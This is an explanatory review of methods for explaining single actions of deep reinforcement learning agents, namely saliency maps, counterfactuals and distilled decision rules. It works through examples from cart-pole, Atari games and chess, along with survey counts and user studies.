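# Explaining a single action of a deep reinforcement learning policy: saliency maps, counterfactuals and extracted rules

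## What it means to explain one action of a learned policy

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable to people. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In deep reinforcement learning, the rule that turns the agent's observations into actions is a neural network with too many weights for anyone to read. An engineer can watch such a network play a video game or steer a robot and still not know why it moved left rather than right at a given moment.

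Three families of methods are used to explain a single action. Saliency maps score each part of the input by its influence on the output. Counterfactuals present a changed input that would have led to another action. Distillation builds a readable model, such as a short list of rules, that imitates the network. Researchers took all three from work on classifiers, the networks that assign a label to an image or a record. Unlike a classifier's label, an agent's action helps determine its next input, and much of the debate over these methods stems from that difference.

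### States, rewards and values

The usual formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each discrete timestep t, the environment is in a state Sₜ and the agent takes an action Aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability p(s′ | s, a) that depends only on the current state and action, and returns a reward Rₜ₊₁, a single number. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions it produces.

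Training aims at a high return, the sum of the rewards still to come, in which later rewards count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If an agent earns a reward of 1 for every timestep that a pole stays upright, and γ is 0.99, then a pole that never falls gives a return of 100. Since the environment and the policy may both involve chance, the useful quantities are expected returns. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use the two standard ones:

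V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows π throughout. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows π afterwards. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the difference Q(s, a) − V(s) the advantage of the action, which is the expected gain or loss from starting with a instead of following π.

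### Networks as policies

In a small task, a table can hold one Q-value for every state and action. Atari games have far too many states for a table, so a network estimates the values. The deep Q-network, or DQN, takes the game screen as input and outputs one estimated Q-value per action, and the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate. Other designs output the action probabilities directly.

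The network receives an observation, which may contain less than the full state. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, point out that 128 bytes of console memory fully describe the state of an Atari 2600 game, while humans and agents see only the screen. One frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so DQN takes the last four frames as its input. Hausknecht and Stone instead fed their network one frame at a time and replaced one of its layers with a recurrent layer, whose internal memory (the hidden state) carries over between timesteps. The recurrent network did about as well as DQN on average across nine Atari games. It also learned to play a version of Pong in which each frame had a 50% chance of being blank.

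Stacking frames puts the recent past into the policy's input, where a saliency map can mark it. A recurrent policy keeps the past in its hidden state, so a saliency map of the current screen leaves it out.

### The single timestep, defined

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) sets out two distinctions that carry over from the study of classifiers. The first is between intrinsic and post-hoc explanations. An intrinsic explanation comes from a model that people can read as it stands, such as a small decision tree, while a post-hoc explanation comes from an additional model or procedure applied to an existing network. The second is between local explanations, which concern a single output, and global explanations, which concern the whole model. In reinforcement learning, local explanations are about specific actions at a point in time (*xSRL*;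 Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025). *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the form of the question they answer: why did the agent choose action a at timestep 82 of episode 137?

A single-timestep explanation is narrower than a local one. Write xₜ for everything the policy receives at timestep t. That may be one observation, a stack of frames or, for a recurrent policy, an observation together with the hidden state. A single-timestep explanation is then the result of some procedure e that has only the policy and this input to work on:

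Eₜ = e(π, xₜ)

The procedure may run the policy on any number of altered inputs and compare the outputs. It may also include parts fitted beforehand to recorded states. But it may not run the environment forward from xₜ, and it has no record of what came before or after xₜ.

Under this definition, two moments with the same xₜ receive the same explanation, even if the agent reached them in different ways. Once e and π are fixed, the explanation for a given xₜ would also stay the same if the environment's dynamics changed so that the chosen action led to failure.

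### A pole on a cart

An invented example, small enough to work by hand, shows what each family delivers. A pole stands hinged on a cart, and the policy must push the cart left or right to keep the pole up. It receives two numbers: the pole's angle in radians (positive when the pole leans right) and its angular velocity in radians per second. The policy computes a score,

score = angle + 0.5 × angular velocity,

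and pushes right if the score is above 0, otherwise left. At one moment the angle is 0.02 and the angular velocity is −0.10, so the pole leans slightly right while swinging back to the left. The score is 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, and the policy pushes left.

The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which gives the change in the score per unit of change in each input. Here it is (1, 0.5), so the score is twice as sensitive to the angle as to the velocity. Multiplying each slope by the input's actual value gives 0.02 for the angle and −0.05 for the velocity, so the velocity now outweighs the angle. Both results are correct, because the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each input, while the products measure how much each input contributed to it. Because the score is linear, the gradient is the same in every state, including those where the policy pushes right.

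Methods that remove information instead of taking slopes need a further assumption. Beechey and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that turns right after reading a road sign showing a direction and a distance. They score each item by its Shapley value, which is the average change in the probability of turning right when that item becomes known, over every order in which the items could be revealed. Suppose the car follows the direction when it is visible and otherwise picks a side at random. The direction then scores 0.5 and the distance 0. If instead either item alone were enough to make the car turn right, each would score 0.25. Both cars behave identically at this junction when the whole sign is visible, so the explanations differ only because of what each car would do with part of the sign missing, which may never happen on the road.

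A counterfactual for the pole is the nearest input at which the action flips. The boundary between left and right is the line where the score equals 0, and the closest point on it to (0.02, −0.10) is (0.044, −0.088). If the pole had leaned about 0.024 radians further right and swung back a little more slowly, putting the input just beyond that point, the policy would have pushed right.

Distillation would record many states along with the policy's action in each, then fit a simple model to them. A tree with a single split might be "if the angular velocity is above 0, push right; otherwise push left". At the moment in question, this rule gives the correct action and a reason short enough to remember. How often it is correct elsewhere depends on which states come up. If angles are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, and velocities evenly between −0.4 and 0.4, the rule agrees with the policy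 in 87.5% of states, a share called the rule's fidelity. They disagree, for example, at angle 0.04 and velocity −0.05, where the policy pushes right and the rule gives left.

### What the present input leaves out

There is a good argument that an explanation of an action in terms of the present input xₜ is complete. The policy is a function of xₜ, so once xₜ is known, nothing else can affect its output. On this view, history and consequences belong to a separate inquiry. The argument is hard to fault for a classifier. Milani and colleagues note that many methods treat the state simply as the input data and the action as its label. These tools, borrowed from classification, fit problems that involve only mapping inputs to labels.

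*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) explains why the current input is usually not enough to explain an action. Supervised learning assumes that examples are independent, but an agent reaches a state through earlier states and actions, and it may act for the sake of something many steps away. In the paper's example, an agent on a grid has to pick up a key, carry it to the lock of the same colour and avoid squares of ice that sometimes bring a large penalty. If a user asks why the agent moved right, the answer could be that it had picked up the blue key earlier, that it was heading for a distant goal, or that it preferred a fast route across ice to a slow, safe one. None of these answers identifies which squares influenced the network. The first is the easiest to reconcile with single-timestep methods, since the key can affect the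 action only if the current input xₜ contains some trace of it. The other two concern the purpose of the move, which an attribution over inputs cannot express.

The pole example has the same gap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a timestep lasts 0.02 seconds, that each push left adds 0.30 to the angular velocity and each push right subtracts 0.30, and that gravity is negligible over one timestep. After the push left, the angle is 0.018 and the velocity is 0.20. The score is now 0.118, so the policy pushes right. That brings the angle to 0.022 and the velocity to −0.10, almost exactly where they began, and the policy pushes left again. The cart shakes while the pole creeps to the right. Someone who asked "why left?" might well have wanted to hear about the shaking. It appears in none of the three explanations because it arises from the closed loop between the policy and the environment.

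An input can also determine an action without affecting the outcome. In the driving example of Beechey and colleagues, a sign fully accounts for the turn at the first junction, but it has no influence on the distance travelled because the left and right routes to the destination are equally long. They therefore explain behaviour and outcomes separately, with a different calculation for each. A Q-value alone does not explain the outcome, because it compresses the expected future into one number. A saliency map of that number shows which inputs change the estimate, but not which future events the estimate reflects.

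The changed state in a counterfactual may be impossible to reach from the current one. If each push shifts the velocity by exactly 0.30, a pole now moving at −0.10 can later move at 0.20 or −0.40, but never at −0.088. So the nearest boundary point describes the policy correctly, but it is a situation that cannot follow from this one. According to *RACCER* (2023), earlier counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning judged closeness by the same feature-based measures as supervised learning, which ignore how many actions separate two states.

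Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, measured how often generated counterfactuals are plausible. Their policy uses 38 input features to move bicycles among five stations in a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. They generated counterfactuals for 100 selected states with four methods. One trains a generative network on recorded data and alters the state directly, while the other three search among states that the simulator can reach. They counted a counterfactual as plausible if no station stored or lent more bicycles than its capacity and no shortage exceeded that capacity. Counterfactuals from the generative method were plausible 82% of the time, and those from the three search methods were plausible 100% of the time.

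The test is lenient, since a state can respect every capacity limit and still never occur, and a method that takes its states from the simulator could hardly fail it. Still, the 18% of failures show that a method fitted to real recorded states can propose impossible ones. Searching for reachable states took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation, while the generative network took less than a millisecond after about 16 hours of training. The searches are not single-timestep explanations by the definition above, because they run the environment.

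The three explanations also don't account for the policy's weights. The values 1 and 0.5 came from training with a particular reward and a particular run of experience. If the reward had included a small penalty for each push, training might have produced different weights. The gradient, the boundary point and the rule would then reflect those weights without showing that the penalty had influenced them. Milani and colleagues put explanations that trace behaviour to training experience or to the reward in a separate category from those about the immediate context of an action.

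Some questions about a policy concern a pattern across many actions and can't be asked about a single one. Rachum and colleagues describe a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* in answer to 10% of all queries. Its operators would urgently want to know why it plays the song so often, even though each individual choice of the song is unobjectionable.

### Where the research has gone

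*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers published up to 2024 by what they aim to explain. It lists 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences of interaction, with a few counted more than once. Saulières suspects that this distribution reflects the influence of research on classifiers, where nearly every method explains either one decision or the entire model and there are no sequences to explain. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys and found similar proportions, with 192, 105 and 11 works in the same categories. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because one of the three surveys was an earlier version of Saulières's.

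Among the works on single actions, 54 rank the features of the current state by importance. Of these, 32 use saliency maps and only 5 use counterfactual states. Another 31 justify an action by its expected outcomes, such as the states or rewards likely to follow, so explanations of a single action can also cover later timesteps. There is less evidence that the explanations help anyone, since only 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field included a user study.

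Saulières lists 34 distillation works, which build a readable surrogate for an opaque policy, half of them using decision trees. He classes them as explaining whole policies because their main product is a model of the policy and the explanation of an action is "simply derived from it". Milani and colleagues had put the same kind of work under the features that matter for single actions. Both placements are defensible. A tree covers every state, but each of its rules maps one state to one action, and a person who wants to know why the cart went left follows a single path from the root to a leaf. That path depends only on the present input, so it is a single-timestep explanation. Moving the 34 works to the single-action category would change the totals to 142 and 124 and leave sequences at 13.

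The derivation introduces a risk that the other two families avoid, because a path through a tree comes from a copy of the policy, while a gradient or a boundary point comes from the policy itself. Milani and colleagues warn that such methods still explain the approximated model and not the original policy. In the pole example, this caveat applies to one state in eight.

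## Blurring the screen: saliency maps of Atari agents

The gradient for the pole on the cart had two numbers. For a policy that plays an Atari game from the screen, the gradient is an image with one slope for each of several thousand pixels. Researchers first displayed that image over the game. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) instead blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the policy's output changed. Their study established perturbation saliency in deep reinforcement learning.

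### Pixel gradients and masked objects

Gradient maps came to game-playing agents with a new kind of network. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a network with two branches, one estimating the state value V and the other the advantage A of each action. The network then combines the two into Q-values. To find out which parts of the screen each branch relied on, they computed the absolute gradient of each output with respect to the input frames:

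|∇ₛ V(s)| and |∇ₛ A(s, a*)|

Here a* is the action with the largest estimated advantage. In the driving game Enduro, the value map highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display. The advantage map was almost blank on an open road and lit up when a car was immediately ahead. That fits the meaning of advantage, since steering left or right makes little difference when there is nothing to hit. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) added gradient maps to a tool that plots 120,000 game states as points on a chart. Clicking a point shows the frame and its map.

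In a 2017 workshop version of their paper, Greydanus and colleagues reported that gradient maps were difficult to interpret over whole games. The reason they gave was that a step along the gradient, the direction in pixel space that raises an output fastest, usually leads to an image that the game would never show. Gradient maps are still used, however. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) applies them to agents that play at different screen resolutions, and keeps only the pixels whose normalized gradient exceeds 0.1.

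Masking whole objects gives a map that is easier to read. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, work they had first presented in 2017, located each object on the screen by comparing it with hand-made template images. They then painted the object over with the background colour and recorded the change in the Q-value of the chosen action:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

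An object raises the estimated return if its w is positive and lowers it if its w is negative. In one Ms. Pacman state, an agent moved left towards a ghost. The map highlighted a bean on the far side of the ghost but not the ghost itself, which suggests why the agent made the mistake. The method needs templates for every game, and an object the matching step misses gets no score. In tests on 100 images from each of five games, the matching step missed between 4% and 12% of objects.

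### From a blurred patch to a map

Each agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied uses one network to compute two outputs. The actor gives the probability of each action, and the critic estimates the expected return. The network receives a single greyscale frame of 80 × 80 pixels and passes it through four convolutional layers, then a recurrent memory layer with 256 units. Each agent trained on 40 million frames of its game.

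To score the pixel at position (i, j), the method first makes a blurred copy A(Iₜ) of the whole current frame Iₜ. It then mixes the original and the copy, using a mask M(i, j) that is close to 1 at the chosen pixel and fades to 0 with distance:

Φ(Iₜ, i, j) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(Iₜ) ⊙ M(i, j)

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask is a two-dimensional bell curve with a variance of 25, or a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so the result is the original frame with one blurred spot that fades out at the edges. If the mask peaks at 1, a pixel 5 pixels from the centre is 61% blurred copy and 39% original, and one 15 pixels away is about 99% original.

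Earlier work on image classifiers covered patches of the image with a grey square. But a square adds edges and colour, and Greydanus and colleagues remark that it might make a classifier more confident that the picture contains an elephant. Blurring a patch adds less to the image. For example, blurring the ball in Pong spreads out its pixels, so the network still receives a ball, but its position is less exact.

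Next, the method runs the network on the altered frame and compares the outputs. Write u for the logits, the numbers that the network computes for each action just before it converts them into probabilities. I₁:ₜ stands for all frames up to the present, and I′₁:ₜ for the same frames with only the last one blurred. The score is half the squared distance between the two sets of logits:

S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖u(I₁:ₜ) − u(I′₁:ₜ)‖²

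Suppose a game has three actions with logits 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and blurring a patch changes them to 1.4, 0.9 and −1.0. The differences are 0.6, −0.4 and 0, so the score is ½ × (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.26. Squaring discards the sign that the object maps had, so the score doesn't show whether the patch raised or lowered an action's logit.

Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did. But logits can change without affecting the action probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If a blur raised all three logits by 1, the score would be 1.5, almost six times as high, yet the probabilities would stay the same. The score also adds up changes for every action, so it does not single out the one the agent took. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) describes a related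 ambiguity in agents that output Q-values, which combine the value of the state with the value of each action.

The critic has its own map, in which each score is half the squared change in the value estimate. Scoring every pixel would take 6,400 altered frames per timestep, so Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes only 256. They enlarged the grid to the size of the game screen and overlaid the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red.

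The two colours are scaled separately. In the code notebook that Greydanus (2017) published under the paper's title, a hand-set factor controls the brightness of each overlay. For a frame of Breakout, the factor is 200 for the actor and 100 for the critic. A viewer can compare two regions within the blue map, but a bright red patch beside a dim blue one does not mean that the region matters more to the critic than to the actor.

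### Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout

Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of three episodes, each 2,000 frames long, and noted whatever stood out. All three agents played well above human level.

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching the game alone, Greydanus and colleagues had supposed that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top, but the saliency maps suggested otherwise. As the ball approached and the agent positioned its paddle for the winning shot, the map highlighted little besides that paddle, not even the ball. After the shot, the highlight moved entirely to the ball. They concluded that the agent had overfitted to this deterministic opponent by learning a precise series of actions that reliably beats it.

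Later work suggests that Pong agents may overfit, but it also weakens the case for using saliency maps to detect this. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, hid the opponent's paddle from agents that had high scores and sensible-looking importance maps. The agents then failed even to catch the ball. The game makes the opponent follow the ball, so the height of its paddle indicates the height of the ball, and the agents had come to rely on this. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, point out that maps for such agents highlight the ball and both paddles. A viewer would take this as a sign of good play. Delfosse and colleagues' agents took four stacked frames as input and learned with a different algorithm, so Greydanus's agent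 may not have used the same shortcut.

In Space Invaders, Greydanus and colleagues could not tell by watching whether the agent sprayed shots at dense groups of aliens or picked out individual targets. The actor's map highlighted a particular alien first, and the critic's map highlighted the same alien later, as the agent fired. They took the critic's map as showing anticipation of the reward, and described the agent's behavior as a sophisticated aiming strategy.

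The Breakout agent dug a tunnel through one side of the brick wall so that the ball could bounce behind it and score quickly. The far left of the wall became salient in the critic's map within a single frame and stayed salient for about 70 frames, although the researchers had expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. They described a "tunneling mode" that the agent enters and leaves. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) later tested this account. Even taken at face value, the map cannot directly explain why the paddle moved, because it shows which bricks affect the critic's estimate of the return, and the critic does not choose actions.

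The same team also used the maps to find out why weak agents failed. Their Ms. Pacman agents seemed to follow the corridors they had cleared and ignore the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received zero rather than a penalty when a ghost caught it. In Enduro, the actor's map highlighted the distant mountains instead of a nearby car, which the team interpreted as a distraction that held the agent back. Wang and colleagues had seen their value map light up at the horizon in the same game and interpreted that as sensible foresight. The maps explain different outputs and both interpretations may be right, but in each case the researchers supplied the reason themselves, partly from knowing the agent's score.

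Greydanus and colleagues also compared maps from different stages of training, and saw the highlights settle on the ball, the paddle and the tunnel site as the Breakout agent improved. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, quantified this kind of comparison by adding up the saliency of each object over a fixed set of 50 inputs and tracking the totals through training. In Breakout, the bricks ended up with about 60% of the total for two algorithms that learn Q-values, and about 20% for two actor-critic algorithms. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the first pair lost nearly all their score during much of training, while the second pair played as before. This is better evidence than a highlighted region in a video, because a separate experiment confirmed that the first pair depended on the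 bricks. However, it describes an agent's habits across many frames and doesn't explain why the agent moved the paddle in any one of them.

### Agents trained to cheat

A saliency map of a trained Atari agent normally can't be checked against a known answer, because nobody knows in advance which pixels the agent relies on. Greydanus and colleagues created a case with a known answer by adding a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. One pixel in the row lit up to mark the action to which a strong agent, the expert, gave the highest probability.

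They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices. One group, the overfit agents, saw true hints and could succeed by reading them off. The control agents saw the same row with random values and had to learn from the game itself. The researchers stopped training after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. They could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, with the overfit agents' maps highlighting the hint pixels.

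Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, note that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in this case, where they had inserted the crucial feature themselves. The case is also easy, because the hint sits in a fixed place, fills a few pixels and contains the whole answer, so a blur over it removes nearly everything the agent needs. The agents learned by imitation, not from rewards, and they did not need to remember anything, since each hint gives the right action for the current frame. The maps passed a test that a useless method would have failed, but the test provides little evidence about how they handle cues spread over several objects or frames.

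The researchers also asked whether saliency maps would help non-experts. They surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University, who watched videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without the maps and then with them. After each pair of videos, the students said which agent they thought had the more robust strategy.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Control agent | Overfit agent | Can't tell |
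|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 35.5% (11 students) | 48.4% (15) | 16.1% (5) |
| Video with saliency map | 58.1% (18 students) | 25.8% (8) | 16.1% (5) |

Seven more students gave the right answer once they had seen the maps. Those who changed their minds generally commented that the overfit agent looked mainly at "the green dots". When asked what the overfit agent used to make its decisions, 67.7% of students named the ball before seeing the maps, and the same share named the hint pixels afterwards. For the control agent, the share who named the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3%. Greydanus and colleagues say this was probably because the maps showed the agent also tracking the paddle and the bricks.

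The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. Every student saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched them twice, so some of the change could come from a second viewing. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the control agent, although the flaw was a row of dots that does not belong in Breakout.

Spotting a suspicious cue is also easier than predicting what an agent will do. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested prediction with the object maps described above. The study showed 40 participants clips of Ms. Pacman that stopped just before an important move. Half the participants then saw three screenshots and half saw three object saliency maps, and everyone guessed the next move. The screenshot group was right 56.5% of the time and the map group 58.0%, which is not a significant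 difference. Results varied widely between scenes. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards the dots.

### The memory behind the frame

The notation I₁:ₜ covers every frame up to time t, but the method blurs only frame t. Greydanus's code feeds the network this blurred frame along with the unchanged memory from the previous timestep.

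For example, suppose a Pong policy estimates the ball's height by giving 90% weight to a prediction from memory and 10% to the current screen, and its logits change in proportion to that estimate. If a blur shifts the ball's apparent height by 2 pixels, the estimate moves by only 0.2 pixels. If the policy relied on the screen alone, the estimate would move by the full 2 pixels. Because the saliency score squares the change in logits, the ball's score is 100 times lower for the policy that uses memory, although both policies depend entirely on where the ball is.

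The Pong map can therefore be read another way. Greydanus and colleagues explained the missing highlight on the ball by saying that its movements are deterministic and need little attention in each frame. This explanation depends on the agent remembering the ball's course. But an agent that tracked the ball closely in memory, and would adapt its shot if the ball behaved differently, could produce the same map as one that plays out a fixed routine. An experimenter could distinguish the two by blurring the ball several frames earlier and running the network forward through the recording to the present. This test would need the earlier frames as well as xₜ, so it would no longer be a single-timestep explanation.

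Greydanus and colleagues acknowledged that their saliency maps left out the agent's memory, and they made a rough attempt to measure its effect. Memory has no spatial layout to blur, so they shrank the whole memory vector by 1% and recorded how much the policy's output changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball hit the paddle. In Space Invaders, they found no clear pattern.

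They called the result preliminary and doubted the obvious interpretation. Just before contact, a small difference in the paddle's position decides where the ball goes, so the policy might be most sensitive then to any disturbance, whether of its memory or of the screen. Disturbing the frame's encoding by the same 1% would have helped to show whether the sensitivity was specific to memory. If both curves peaked together, the peak would not be evidence that memory was especially important then.

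The test has another weakness. Because the change is so small, its effect on each logit is roughly 1% of the sum of every memory entry multiplied by the logit's slope with respect to that entry. These are the same products of slope and input as in the pole example. Products with opposite signs cancel, so a memory whose entries have large but opposing effects could look unimportant. The test also gives only one number per timestep, so it can at best show when memory matters and cannot distinguish a memory of the ball's speed from a memory of the opponent's position.

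### A video of maps

Much of what Greydanus and colleagues reported came from watching maps in order. Aiming and tunnelling happen over dozens of frames, so no single map contains them. The video is a series of single-timestep explanations, each computed from its own frame and hidden state, rather than an explanation of the whole sequence. If someone saved those inputs and computed the maps in random order, every map would be the same.

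The Space Invaders maps still show that the actor's output became sensitive to a certain alien some time before the shot. The aiming explanation also requires that this early sensitivity led to the shot, which the maps cannot establish. An experimenter could test this by removing the alien when the actor's map first highlights it, letting the game run on, and seeing whether the ship still fires at the empty spot.

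*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) interprets saliency maps in a similar way outside games. Its agent steers an aircraft to a target around a no-fly zone, and the target's saliency score rises steadily as the aircraft avoids the zone. The paper divides the flight into distinct phases of decision-making and describes a transition from safety-focused decisions to more goal-oriented ones. But a policy with one unchanging rule, such as "head for the target, and turn away from the zone more sharply the closer it is", could produce a similar series of maps simply because the aircraft flies past the zone.

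## Which action does the map explain? Chess and a fidelity benchmark

Neither the blur score of Greydanus and colleagues nor their critic's map is specific to the action the agent took. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses a chess position to show why this matters. White's best move puts a bishop on b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight on a4 protects the bishop. White's queen, on d1, plays no part in it, but White would be much worse off without the queen after any move, so removing it changes the estimated value and all the Q-values. Both earlier perturbation methods, the blur score and the object-masking score, therefore mark the queen as important.

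A black pawn on c6 causes a different error. Removing it makes another move, bishop to b4, more attractive but doesn't change the return from the chosen move. A score that sums changes over all actions also marks the pawn as salient. The object-masking score uses only the Q-value of the chosen action, so it avoids this error but not the first.

A value map can also miss what matters for the move. Beechey and colleagues examined an agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so the predicted return is 0 in every state, and so is each square's contribution to it. But in one of these states, the agent will lose unless it blocks a line immediately. When the researchers instead calculated how each square affects the actual return through the agent's choice of move, the opponent's two marks scored highest.

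It is still reasonable to map what contributes to a position's value, provided the map isn't taken as an explanation of the move. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, deliberately builds such maps. The method removes pieces in many combinations and gives each piece a Shapley value for its contribution to White's chance of winning. In one position, a free white rook contributes 0.56 to White's side, while a black rook hemmed in by pawns contributes 0.32 to Black's. Spinnato also distinguishes explaining an evaluation from explaining a decision.

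### A score for the chosen action

Puri and colleagues call their own method SARFA, for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. Let â be the action the agent chose in state s, and let s′ be the state after one change, such as removing a piece. SARFA first turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The sum covers all actions that are legal in both states. The agent doesn't choose its actions with these probabilities, since SARFA assumes that it always takes the action with the highest Q-value. P only measures how far the chosen action stands out from the rest. The first ingredient of the score is the drop in this share:

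Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If a change lowers every Q-value by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0. That deals with the queen.

The second ingredient is meant to deal with the pawn. SARFA computes the shares again, this time leaving out the chosen action:

P_rem(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′), where a and a′ range over every action except â

It then compares these shares before and after the change, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This standard measure is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

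D = Σ P_rem(s′, a) × ln [P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a)]

K = 1 / (1 + D)

K is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing, and approaches 0 as their standing changes more. The saliency of the feature is the harmonic mean of the two ingredients, which is low whenever either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values (2, 1, 0) and takes the first, whose share is 0.665. Three changes to the input give these scores:

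| Q-values after the change | Drop in Q of the chosen action | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1): all three fall by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0): only the first falls | 1 | 0.243 | 1 | 0.39 |
| (2, 2, 0): only the second rises | 0 | 0.197 | 0.937 | 0.33 |

The first row corresponds to the queen and the second to the knight. The plain difference in Q-values does not distinguish them, but SARFA does. The third row corresponds to the pawn, which scores almost as high as the knight even though Puri and colleagues say it should not be salient. The penalty for affecting other actions has little effect here. With K fixed at 1, the score would be 0.329 instead of 0.325, and even if D were as large as 1, it would only fall to 0.28. This is because the harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two terms, which is usually Δp.

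Whether this is a fault depends on which question the map is meant to answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), which is about image classifiers, separates maps that answer "why A?" from maps that answer "why A rather than B?". In the third row, the change closes the gap between the first and second actions, so the feature is a good reason for preferring the first to the second. The gap between the first and third actions is 2 both before and after the change, so the feature gives no reason for preferring the first to the third. SARFA combines all the alternatives into a single number, so it can't separate these two answers.

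The score also depends on the scale of the Q-values. If all of them were ten times as large, the second row would score 0.67, and if they were a tenth as large, it would score 0.04. The agent would choose the same actions in each case.

### Forty chess players and fifteen puzzles

Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps help people find the best move in chess puzzles. They showed 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of good club players. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

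| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| Score of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Score of Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players did worse with either older kind of map than with no map. Puri and colleagues noticed that the maps made with Greydanus's score often confused people by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. They call the maps made with Iyer's score "marginally better" than no map, but their table shows that players with those maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles and took about 25 seconds longer on each. They also report in the introduction that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and cut the time by 31% compared with existing methods. But in the table, players were 32 percentage points more accurate with SARFA than with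 the better of the two older methods, and only 6% faster.

If the table is right, SARFA's advantage over no map is about 16 percentage points. The study reports no margin of error. If the answers were split evenly, each condition would have about 150, but they would not be independent because each player answered several puzzles.

The maps may also have helped for reasons that had little to do with explanation. They explained the moves of a very strong chess engine, so they highlighted the pieces involved in the solution. If a grandmaster had circled the same pieces by hand, the players would have done just as well, but they would have learned nothing about the engine's calculations.

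A second test has the same limit. Puri and colleagues asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and used the majority view. SARFA's scores reached an AUC of 0.92, meaning a piece the experts considered important outscored an unimportant one about 92% of the time. The AUC stayed at 0.92 when the researchers removed a random piece that the experts had not marked. The harmonic mean also matched the experts better than either of its two components alone, or than their average, geometric mean or minimum. As Huber and colleagues point out, this test measures agreement with human reasoning, not fidelity to the agent's. If an engine found the right move for reasons that no human would recognise, a faithful map would score badly.

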